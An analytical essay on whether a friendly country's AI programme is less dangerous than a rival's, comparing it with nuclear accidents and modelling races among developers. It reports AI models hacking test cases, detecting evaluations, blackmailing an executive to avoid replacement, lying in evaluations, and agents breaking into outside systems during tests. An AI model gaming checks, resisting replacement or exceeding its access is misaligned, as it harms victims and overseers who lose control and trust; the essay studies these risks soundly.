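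He returned to these problems in *On the Brink*, his review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents for The American Scholar. In 1980 a repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket, which pierced the missile and started a fuel leak. Hours later a spark from a fan ignited the vapour. The explosion threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, and it landed about 200 yards away without detonating. The Air Force blamed the mechanic who had switched on the fan. He died soon afterwards, but his surviving colleague disputed the Air Force's account. In 2007 a B-52 flew across the United States with six nuclear-armed missiles that nobody knew were on board, because everyone assumed somebody else had checked.

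The physical protection also had weaknesses. National Security Archive documents describe a recurring fear in the 1960s and 1970s that some weapons could detonate accidentally and set off others on the same bomber or in the same store. A war started by mistake, perhaps through the kind of accidental launch that worries Dalton, would not stay local. A fair comparison has to count accidental war as part of the nuclear risk that does not depend on who owns the weapons, and it may be the largest part.

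Still, an AI system may have aims, make plans and get better with practice at defeating its own safeguards. A warhead's strong link has to withstand heat, impact and stray electricity, which do not adapt to defeat it.

### How a model can end up with the wrong aims

The people who train a model cannot write their intentions into its weights. They can only reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and misalignment comes from the gap between what they intend and what the model learns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways this goes wrong.

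Suppose a well-meaning company in an allied country wants a model that writes correct software. Correctness is hard to score, so the company uses a program that runs some tests on the model's code and rewards the model if the code passes. Passing the tests is a proxy for correctness.

During training the model makes many attempts. Some pass because the code is good, and others because the model exploits a weakness in the tests, for example by writing code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. The scoring program can't distinguish the two, so it rewards both, and training makes both more likely. The alignment researcher Jan Leike complained in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early model with a lot of this kind of training, "loves hacking test cases".

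The company may notice the cheating and improve its tests, but a harder problem is that rewards depend on what the model does, and the same behaviour can have many causes. One model might report its mistakes because it has learned to be honest, and another because it has learned that somebody usually checks. Both get full reward as long as the checks continue, but they may behave very differently on jobs that nobody supervises closely.

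More testing may not settle whether a model is safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most capable models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour because of it, so a good result could mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

Misalignment matters to foreign governments because it could do more than produce bad software. The fear is that a more capable system that could plan well might resist correction, even without any hostility towards people, because having more resources and not being switched off would help with almost any aim. Rendall and colleagues stress that such a system could do great harm as a by-product, for instance by using up resources that people need. They mention the suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at good values by itself, but reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligence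 leads to moral insight, and that a system might recognise what is right and not act on it.

The company's good intentions affect this process only through the work the company does. It chooses the rewards, looks for cheating, and decides how long to test the model and whether to release it. This work requires skill, money and patience.

### How likely misalignment is

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the strongest form of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. Lawfare's review of the book gives some reasons to take the possibility of such a system seriously, including that AI could automate AI research and that no law of physics limits machines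 to human intelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, this danger is the same whether the owner is France or North Korea.

Barnett and Scher (2025), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, come close to presenting the argument about owner friendliness in a table. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rates several possible futures for four kinds of risk. One future continues today's light regulation of private companies. In another, the US government leads a single national project that races to build advanced AI.

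| Risk | Light regulation | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse | High | Low |
| War | Medium | High |
| Harmful values or regimes becoming permanent | Medium | High |

Even for someone who trusts Washington completely, the national project improves only the rating for misuse. The risk of losing control stays high because the government would use the same methods as the companies. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement and come from the same institute as the book, so they aren't independent support for it. Barnett and Scher would prefer governments to build the ability to halt frontier AI everywhere.

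Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, write that most experts who raise the possibility of extinction from AI claim only that nobody knows enough to dismiss it, not that it is likely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher. However, power-seeking includes much that falls short of catastrophe.

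Others think the problem looks manageable. Leike argues that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", although he had seen worrying behaviour in several companies' models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as fairly well aligned but still predicts serious difficulty. Another reason for optimism is that today's systems often behave rather like people, whereas some earlier pessimists expected any powerful AI to pursue a single goal ruthlessly.

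According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy spending on safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. He regards the risk as "very elastic to how much people try".

If Greenblatt is right, the owner matters a good deal because the risk depends on how much effort it puts into safety. An unfriendly government that spends heavily on safety would face less risk than a friendly one that spends little, at least for this kind of danger.

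The argument would be weaker if researchers found a cheap and reliable method of alignment that every competent developer used. AI systems would then do what their owners wanted, and the owners' intentions would become the main source of danger. In the invented figures used earlier, the less dangerous AI programme carried 20 units of danger from its owner's intentions and 30 from other sources. If better alignment cut the 30 to 5, a friendly owner would remove 18 of the remaining 25 units, or 72 per cent, which is not far below the 81 per cent in the nuclear example. The claim that more of the danger from AI than from nuclear weapons is independent of the owner therefore depends heavily on alignment remaining difficult, or on theft and spread accounting for much of the danger even with good alignment.

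### The same flaw in an ally's system and a rival's

To isolate the effect of the owner's friendliness, suppose that a company in an allied country and a company in a rival country train identical models. Both models pass every test, but both have a flaw that nobody has found. Given a long task and wide access to computers, they will take over other people's machines to get more computing power. American officials have to decide how much to worry about each programme.

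They would find some dangers exactly the same and others very different.

| Danger to the United States | Ally's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Testers miss the flaw | Same | Same |
| The model takes over outside computers, given the same task and access | Same | Same |
| The owner deliberately uses the model against the United States | Unlikely | A serious possibility |
| The flaw does damage inside American government networks | More likely, if the allies share systems | Less likely |
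| The owner conceals an accident or refuses help | Less likely | More likely |
| American officials mistake an accident for an attack | Less likely | More likely |

The first two rows contain the main argument for discounting the owner's friendliness. The same weights will produce the same behaviour in Paris as in Beijing if people use the model in the same way.

Friendliness matters most after something has gone wrong. An ally is more likely to report the problem, share its records and switch the model off when asked. Similar cooperation helped after the American nuclear accidents in Spain and Greenland, where Spanish and Danish representatives monitored the clean-ups and the United States removed the contaminated soil and ice. If Soviet bombers had scattered plutonium over Spain, both the clean-up and the crisis would probably have gone less smoothly.

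So even when an accident's cause doesn't depend on who owns the technology, the damage can still depend partly on relations between the countries. A friend's cooperation helps more when the damage happens slowly. It helped a lot at Palomares, where the search for the last bomb could take nearly three months. It would help much less with an AI system that copied itself quickly or hid what it was doing. Rendall and colleagues think that people could stop a system determined to resist them only before it became superintelligent. If so, cooperation would have to start during development, and the ally would have to let outsiders examine its models before anything went wrong.

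An ally also may not be candid. The company involved may want to protect its share price, and ministers may not want to admit that they approved the system. After the Damascus accident, the US Air Force was protecting itself from embarrassment even when dealing with its own government.

Trust in an AI model's owner can make people less careful with the model. American agencies would probably keep a rival's model well away from their networks, but they might buy an ally's model for logistics or intelligence work because they trust the ally. A hidden flaw in the ally's model would then have more opportunities to do damage in the United States.

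### Incidents in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show what such failures look like now better than examples about imaginary companies do. They involved American developers, whose government did not intend any of the damage.

The best-known incident took place between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that uses computers itself to carry out tasks. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test and believed that the agents were isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *Incident Technical Report* (2026).

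On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the incident. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite both reports, along with one from the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The case fits the account of proxies fairly well, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, while many of its agents apparently sought information about the score.

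On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had configured the tests wrongly. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. Australia, an American ally, had no quarrel with OpenAI or the US government, but that did not keep the agent out. Australia's position was a little like Spain's in 1966, though the damage was far smaller.

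A sceptic could reasonably say that these incidents were small and fell far short of a world-ending catastrophe. The break-ins to outsiders' computers were serious for the victims, but the companies stopped the agents, and nothing suggests that any of the models was close to escaping human control for good.

The sceptic can also point to how the tests were set up. If a company tells a model to attack a practice target and carelessly connects it to a real one, the model may simply be following its instructions as it understood them, which would be an ordinary accident involving no wrong aims. Anthropic's tests were described as misconfigured, so this is a plausible reading of at least some of its cases. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence of misalignment because of what METR concluded about the agents' purpose, although it also happened in a test where hacking was the task.

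The argument about friendliness doesn't depend much on which explanation is correct, because a well-meaning developer can misconfigure a test or train a model that chases its score. The incidents support the claim that friendly owners have AI accidents that harm outsiders, but they provide very little evidence about how large such accidents could become.

Thirty-two nuclear weapons accidents in three decades led to no nuclear explosion. Engineers could explain why a burning bomb would probably not produce one, because the explosive had to go off evenly and a fire doesn't set it off that way. The record may be less reassuring for AI, where the nearest thing to a physical limit is that large models need specialised chips, so a stray copy could not run on just any computer. That is a real obstacle today, but Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence to get round it by spreading copies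 through the internet or persuading people to keep it running. Nobody has tested that prediction, and nobody has an equivalent of the strong link in nuclear weapons that would make the prediction safe to ignore.

### Whether friendly developers are more careful

Real developers differ, an important fact that the thought experiment leaves out by assuming identical models. If companies in friendly countries take more care, friendliness could be a useful sign of safety even though it doesn't cause it. There is some evidence for this. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted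 to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The evaluator was an American agency with an interest in the result, but that would not easily explain such a large gap. A bigger limitation is that the tests measured how well a model resists people who try to misuse or hijack it. A model could score very well on them and still have aims of its own that its developer had missed.

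Comparisons of misaligned behaviour show less of a national pattern. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, and all these models are now old, so the percentages don't predict what current models do in ordinary work. But the Chinese model failed in the same way as the American ones, and no more often.

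Besides the cheating by Anthropic's model, Leike mentions high rates of deception in evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and frequent lying by its successor, o3. These examples are known partly because both companies take alignment seriously enough to employ people to look for such behaviour, and a developer that doesn't look will have fewer such results to publish.

Ratings of the companies themselves provide mixed evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F. The grades depend partly on how much each company publishes, which may lower the scores of companies used to dealing privately with their regulators.

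The Chinese companies came last, so guessing a company's grade from its nationality alone would have worked better than chance. But Anthropic and Meta, both American, were more than a full grade apart, and nationality cannot explain that gap. The companies differ in how much they spend on safety, whom they employ and how much risk their managers will accept. An official who wanted to know whether a French or South Korean developer was careful would learn more from inspecting the developer than from knowing that its country is an ally.

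Friendship could make the inspection easier, because an ally is more likely to let American experts in. It might also bring shared standards and technical help. But officials would still have to obtain these benefits, and they would lose their best opportunity to ask if they accepted a programme merely because its owner is a friend.

Friendly entrants would also be newcomers. Sagan expected new nuclear states to have more accidents than established ones, and he made no exception for America's allies. A new AI developer will have less experience of finding flaws in powerful models and will be trying to catch up with richer companies. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of losing a race can lead even responsible developers to cut corners. An ally that builds its own model because it no longer wants to depend on Washington might feel that pressure strongly, even if the two governments are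 otherwise on good terms.

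## How much risk one more friendly developer adds

In the invented figures used earlier, a friendly owner removed a smaller share of the danger from AI than from nuclear weapons. That can happen even when the owner removes the same amount of danger from both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nuclear programme carries 9 units of danger from its owner's intentions and 1 from other sources, while an AI programme carries 9 of each. A perfectly trustworthy owner, who removes all the danger from intentions, would remove 9 of the 10 units of nuclear danger and 9 of the 18 units of AI danger.

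In this case, friendliness reduces the danger by the same amount for AI as for nuclear weapons, but a government that accepts both programmes still faces nine times as much danger from the AI one. It should worry about the danger that remains, because the amount that friendliness removed doesn't show how much is left.

The two parts have different causes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists five catastrophic risks from very capable AI, including deliberate misuse and takeover by a misaligned system. It points out that these risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Preventive war, also on the list, doesn't fit neatly into either part. If Beijing believed that advanced AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, it might attack an American ally to stop the ally's programme, and the ally's goodwill towards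 Washington would not reassure Beijing.

### Counting developers

A friendly entrant would join developers that already exist. Suppose N developers each have a probability p of causing a serious accident in a given year, and their accidents are independent. Each developer avoids an accident with probability 1 − p, so all N avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

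If p is 2 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one accident in a year is 5.9 per cent with three developers, 7.8 per cent with four and 11.4 per cent with six. The fourth developer adds slightly less than its own 2 per cent because in some of the years when it has an accident, one of the others has one too. Over five years, the chance is 26 per cent with three developers and 33 per cent with four.

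If the existing developers together have a probability P of an accident, a newcomer with probability q adds q × (1 − P), so a newcomer adds less risk when the existing risk is already high. If each developer had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, three would bring the total to 87.5 per cent, and a fourth would add only about 6 points. If each developer's chance were 25 per cent, the fourth would add about 10.5 points. Somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone should therefore not care much whether France joins in, unless keeping France out is part of stopping everybody.

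The formula also assumes that the newcomer is as accident-prone as the other developers and that its arrival doesn't change what they do. The invented figures below show what happens when these assumptions are false.

| Assumption | Three developers | With a friendly fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents, 2% each | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| Most accidents have a shared cause | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| The friend lags behind and has a 0.5% chance | 5.9% | 6.4% |
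| The friend lags, and the leader slows down and drops to 1.5% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| The friend lags, and the leader loses safety staff and rises to 3% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

In the shared-cause row, each developer still has roughly a 2 per cent chance of an accident, but 1.5 points of that come from a flaw that would cause an accident at all of them. A friend using the same methods adds only its own separate risk of about half a point. Shared causes are plausible because developers train their models in similar ways. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the Chinese model behaved much like several American ones. However, a shared flaw makes it far more likely that everyone fails together. All three original developers would have an accident in the same year about once in 67 years, compared with less than once in 100,000 years if their 2 per cent risks were independent. After such a joint failure, no developer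 would have a sound system to help the others with.

A follower may be safer than the leader because it mostly repeats steps that another developer has already survived. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes two hazards. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. A follower that uses the leader's methods and learns from its mistakes should face less step hazard, but it still adds state hazard because it runs another powerful model that could go wrong. If the follower uses different methods, or the leader keeps its accidents secret, going second may bring little benefit.

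The friend might also take chips and researchers from existing developers. If an allied programme bought the 3 million chips in Leicht's estimate, American companies might get fewer and advance more slowly. That could cancel the risk the newcomer adds, as in the fourth row. But the leader could lose the people who check its models for flaws, or it could respond to the new competitor by moving staff from safety work to faster development. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift towards speed in a model that divides a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers.

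### When well-meaning developers misjudge a step

More developers can mean more danger even if all of them are honest and want what is best for the world. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member acts on its own judgement, so the step happens if even one of them mistakenly thinks it is a good idea.

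Suppose four allied developers have models that could take over most of their AI research, and each must decide whether to let its model do this without human checks. In this example, that would be a mistake, with a true value of −1 on a scale where anything above zero is worth doing. None of the developers knows the true value. Each makes its own estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

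A developer goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of such an error is about 15.9 per cent, so each developer has roughly an 84 per cent chance of making the right decision. The chance that all four do so is 0.841 to the fourth power, or about 50 per cent, so at least one goes ahead by mistake about half the time. With three developers this would happen 40 per cent of the time, so the fourth adds nearly 10 percentage points.

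None of these developers is hostile, selfish or even biased, since their errors are as likely to make them too cautious as too bold. But the most optimistic one decides for everybody. An American official who knew for certain that all four meant well would still have no reason to lower the 50 per cent figure.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples comes from nuclear weapons. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed that scientists elsewhere could discover the same thing, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was wrong.

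The curse can also prevent a good outcome that needs everyone's participation. Suppose the leading developers agreed to pause until safety research caught up. A friendly newcomer that thought the pause was unnecessary could ruin it by continuing to build, and every additional developer makes it more likely that at least one will think so.

A developer that knows it is one of several can reduce the problem by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. Under the assumptions in one of the paper's examples, two developers should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. If the four developers in the worked case followed that rule, the chance of the mistake would fall from 50 to about 9 per cent. Developers could also agree to be bound by a majority vote. With five developers, the chance that at least one misjudges the step is 58 per cent, but the chance that at least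 three do is 3 per cent.

Friendly developers would probably find it easier than rivals to share their evidence or accept a vote, but this advantage depends on an actual agreement. Leaving the decision to each country's own laws would not be enough because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, the country with the most favourable view of the step would be the most likely to allow it.

The worked case probably exaggerates the effect for AI. Developers read the same research and sometimes use the same outside testers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all four always made the same errors, the chance that at least one would go wrong would be no higher than for a single developer. The curse also applies only to developers that can take the step. A friendly developer that is two years behind can't wrongly switch on the first automated researcher.

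Others doubt that the curse deserves its name. *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly think the curse afflicts even agents who allow for their own fallibility. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises the original paper's concession that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They also suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Neither reply shows that an extra AI developer is harmful, since having more developers also makes it more likely that somebody takes a good step.

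### Racing to the precipice

Developers that misjudge a danger would have acted safely if they had understood it. In a race, developers may understand the danger and accept it, because caution would let somebody else win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple and influential model of this problem.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

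A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

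In the simplest case, the teams know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than seeing another team succeed, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

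For a given μ, this version of the risk depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Going from three teams to four leaves the risk unchanged if enmity falls by a quarter, and raises it if enmity falls by less, unless the risk was zero and remains zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). The next table gives results from their formulas with μ = 1. The units are arbitrary, so only the direction and rough size of the differences are meaningful.

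| What teams know | 3 teams, enmity 1 | 4 teams, enmity 1 | 3 teams, enmity 0.25 | 4 teams, enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 67% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 75% | 80% | 50% | 54% |
| Everybody's | 75% | 80% | 32% | 39% |

A larger μ always lowers the risk, because skill then matters more in deciding the winner, so a team gains less by neglecting safety. Lower enmity never raises the risk and usually lowers it.

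The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to neglect safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) partly revise this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. They find that public information is usually less risky than private information. For allies, openness about a new programme could therefore ease a race or intensify it, depending on what it reveals.

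Extra teams raise the risk of disaster when capabilities are public. They also raise it when nobody knows any team's capability, unless the risk is already zero. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, but only if skill counts for much more than cutting corners. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the formula for this case gives a 56 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 72 per cent with five. At μ = 6, it gives 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

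### Why enmity is an objection

In the argument about owner friendliness, accidents are a danger that the owner's intentions don't affect. *Racing to the Precipice* contradicts this, because in its model a team's feelings about the other teams determine how much safety it chooses. Armstrong and colleagues summarize this as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." In the table, four teams with low enmity are safer than three teams with high enmity, whatever the teams know. If the model is right, an extra friendly developer could be less dangerous than we would expect from the number of developers alone.

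This also affects the first calculation. Suppose friendliness removed the 9 units of the AI programme's danger that come from intentions and also made the owner careful enough to cut the other 9 to 3. Those 3 units would still exceed the single unit left in the nuclear example, but the argument would be much weaker.

The objection has some merit, but it holds only if friendliness between two governments leads to low enmity between their developers. In the model, enmity measures what a team loses when another team succeeds. Two companies in allied countries may wish each other no harm and still have a lot to lose if the other takes the market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies in such a race could keep cutting their spending on safety until even the winner barely benefited.

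Gan's model is meant to separate commercial competition from other reasons to hurry. Three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three. In the main scenario, even if the companies don't dislike each other, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of those, 7.5 come from the contest for a commercial prize, 0.5 from each company counting only its own share of the damage, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience.

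Adding companies to Gan's model raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that extra companies would add no risk if everyone kept the same pace, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. It stops at 81 per cent because the companies can't race any faster. When Gan instead assumes that each new company adds its own hazard, the companies may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. He took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other inputs to match, so the percentages are illustrations. His companies are also all in one country. Still, firms with no quarrel can race hard in his model, which undermines the hope that an ally's developer will be careful because its government is friendly.

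Allied governments may also have their own reasons to hurry. South Korea might not mind an American victory in itself but could still fear relying on a supplier that can cut it off, as Washington briefly cut off foreign users in June 2026. In the model, that fear would count as enmity, even though the two countries are allies. An ally might also be relaxed about American success but desperate to beat China. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other, and mention unequal enmity only as a possible refinement.

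A second reply to the objection is that the model assumes any team can be completely safe if it wants to be. With no enmity, every team chooses s = 1 and nothing goes wrong. But a real developer could take every precaution it knew of and still release a misaligned system, since nobody yet has a reliable way to rule that out. Low enmity removes the motive to cut corners, but careful developers can still make mistakes.

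### Friends who are behind

A friendly entrant would probably start behind the American companies, and several later models include developers that start behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, they can wait and learn more or use a version of it now. Using a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win the competition but also raises the chance of a disaster that harms both.

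According to the public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if enmity is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower holds back from risky technology until it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in this model. As an example of friendliness making a follower safer, Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapons project, while Russia might.

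When the model is extended to three states and enmity is fairly low, a race with one leader and two followers is safer than one where all three are level. A friendly newcomer that stays behind might therefore add little risk, and helping it reach the frontier could increase the risk.

Stafford and colleagues also find that helping a friend make a powerful technology somewhat safer can lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited. In one example with low enmity, states use the most powerful version available when each use carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Above that level the follower may wait, and above about 20 per cent the leader may too. A small improvement in safety could therefore increase the overall danger by bringing the risk of each use below one of these levels, though large improvements are still worth sharing. The researchers find that this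 problem is greater between friendly states, because their low enmity makes them more likely to have been holding back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is less reassuring about followers. In its model of two profit-seeking firms, the firm that is behind always races. The leader gets ahead of safety research by a chosen distance, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, so a distant follower does little harm by itself, but it can end the leader's pause if it catches up.

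An experiment also suggests that people take risks when they are losing, even without any hostility. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice earned more and moved the player one and a half steps, but raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind and when their opponent had just chosen it.

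The evidence from the experiment is fairly weak. The data didn't support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and the players' attitudes to risk. They found the pattern about falling behind in a later exploratory analysis, and the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis. The effect of the opponent's last choice was much clearer. If companies behave the same way, a friendly entrant that sees American companies cutting corners is likely to copy them.

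We can still learn little from the models about an ally entering a race between two hostile powers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, meant to represent the United States and China, though it acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states. Stafford and colleagues include a third state, but they give all three the same level of enmity toward one another.

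### When the extra risk is large, small or zero

An extra friendly developer adds the most risk when it is at or near the frontier and can take dangerous steps that the others have not yet taken safely. It adds more if it uses its own methods, so that its accidents are independent of the others', and if its arrival makes the American companies hurry. The total danger from existing developers must also be well short of certain, or the newcomer can add little. Under these conditions the simple formula may understate the added risk, because it leaves out how the newcomer changes other developers' behaviour.

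The added risk is small if the friendly developer stays well behind, learns from the leader's accidents and doesn't cut corners to catch up. It is also small if nearly all the danger comes from a flaw that existing developers share, since their methods are likely to fail whether or not another developer uses them. A government that relied on either condition would need to check the developer's programme regularly, because the developer could catch up or change its methods while remaining friendly.

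The added risk also depends on what would have happened otherwise. A friendly fourth developer is mostly safer than a hostile one in the race models, and its intentions are less dangerous too. Compared with having no fourth developer, however, adding a friendly one usually raises the risk unless it also makes the existing developers less hostile to each other. A new French company seems unlikely to make American and Chinese companies less afraid of each other.

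A friendly developer adds no risk if it takes over work that a less careful developer would have done, or if it joins an existing programme without making it faster or less safe. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which a state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper finds that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is of certain sizes.

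## Theft and leakage of a friend's models

In the 1970s a theft from three American allies gave Pakistan much of what it needed to build a nuclear bomb. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a contractor to Urenco, the uranium enrichment consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Urenco's centrifuges made fuel for power stations, but similar machines can enrich uranium further for a bomb. After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan offered to help the Pakistani government. He went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that supplied their parts.

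Pakistan then needed about ten years before it could build a weapon. Khan's laboratory had to make thousands of precise centrifuges and get them to work together, and Pakistan did not test a bomb until May 1998. By then his network was selling the technology abroad. Iran began buying in about 1987, North Korea got centrifuges in the 1990s, and Libya became a major customer in 1997. Libya also received a bomb design, but it had not enriched any uranium when it abandoned the project in December 2003. Khan confessed on television two months later.

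Governments therefore had years to act between the theft and the first weapon, but they made little use of them. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister in the 1970s and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could monitor him. In the 1980s Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme because it wanted help in Afghanistan, as Dalton describes.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were all on good terms with the United States, and none of them wanted Pakistan to have the bomb, but their friendliness did not protect the designs. Khan's later sales are harder to classify. Pakistan's government has maintained that he acted without its approval, which many outsiders doubt. The sales were a failure of safekeeping if he did, but reflected the owner's intentions if the government approved them. Either way, theft was already a risk with nuclear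 technology, so anyone making the argument about AI needs a reason to think that theft matters more there.

### What the taker gets

Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas Khan took instructions for building machines that could make the material for a bomb. RAND, an American think tank, put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million in a 2024 report on protecting weights, and the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work that out from the weights.

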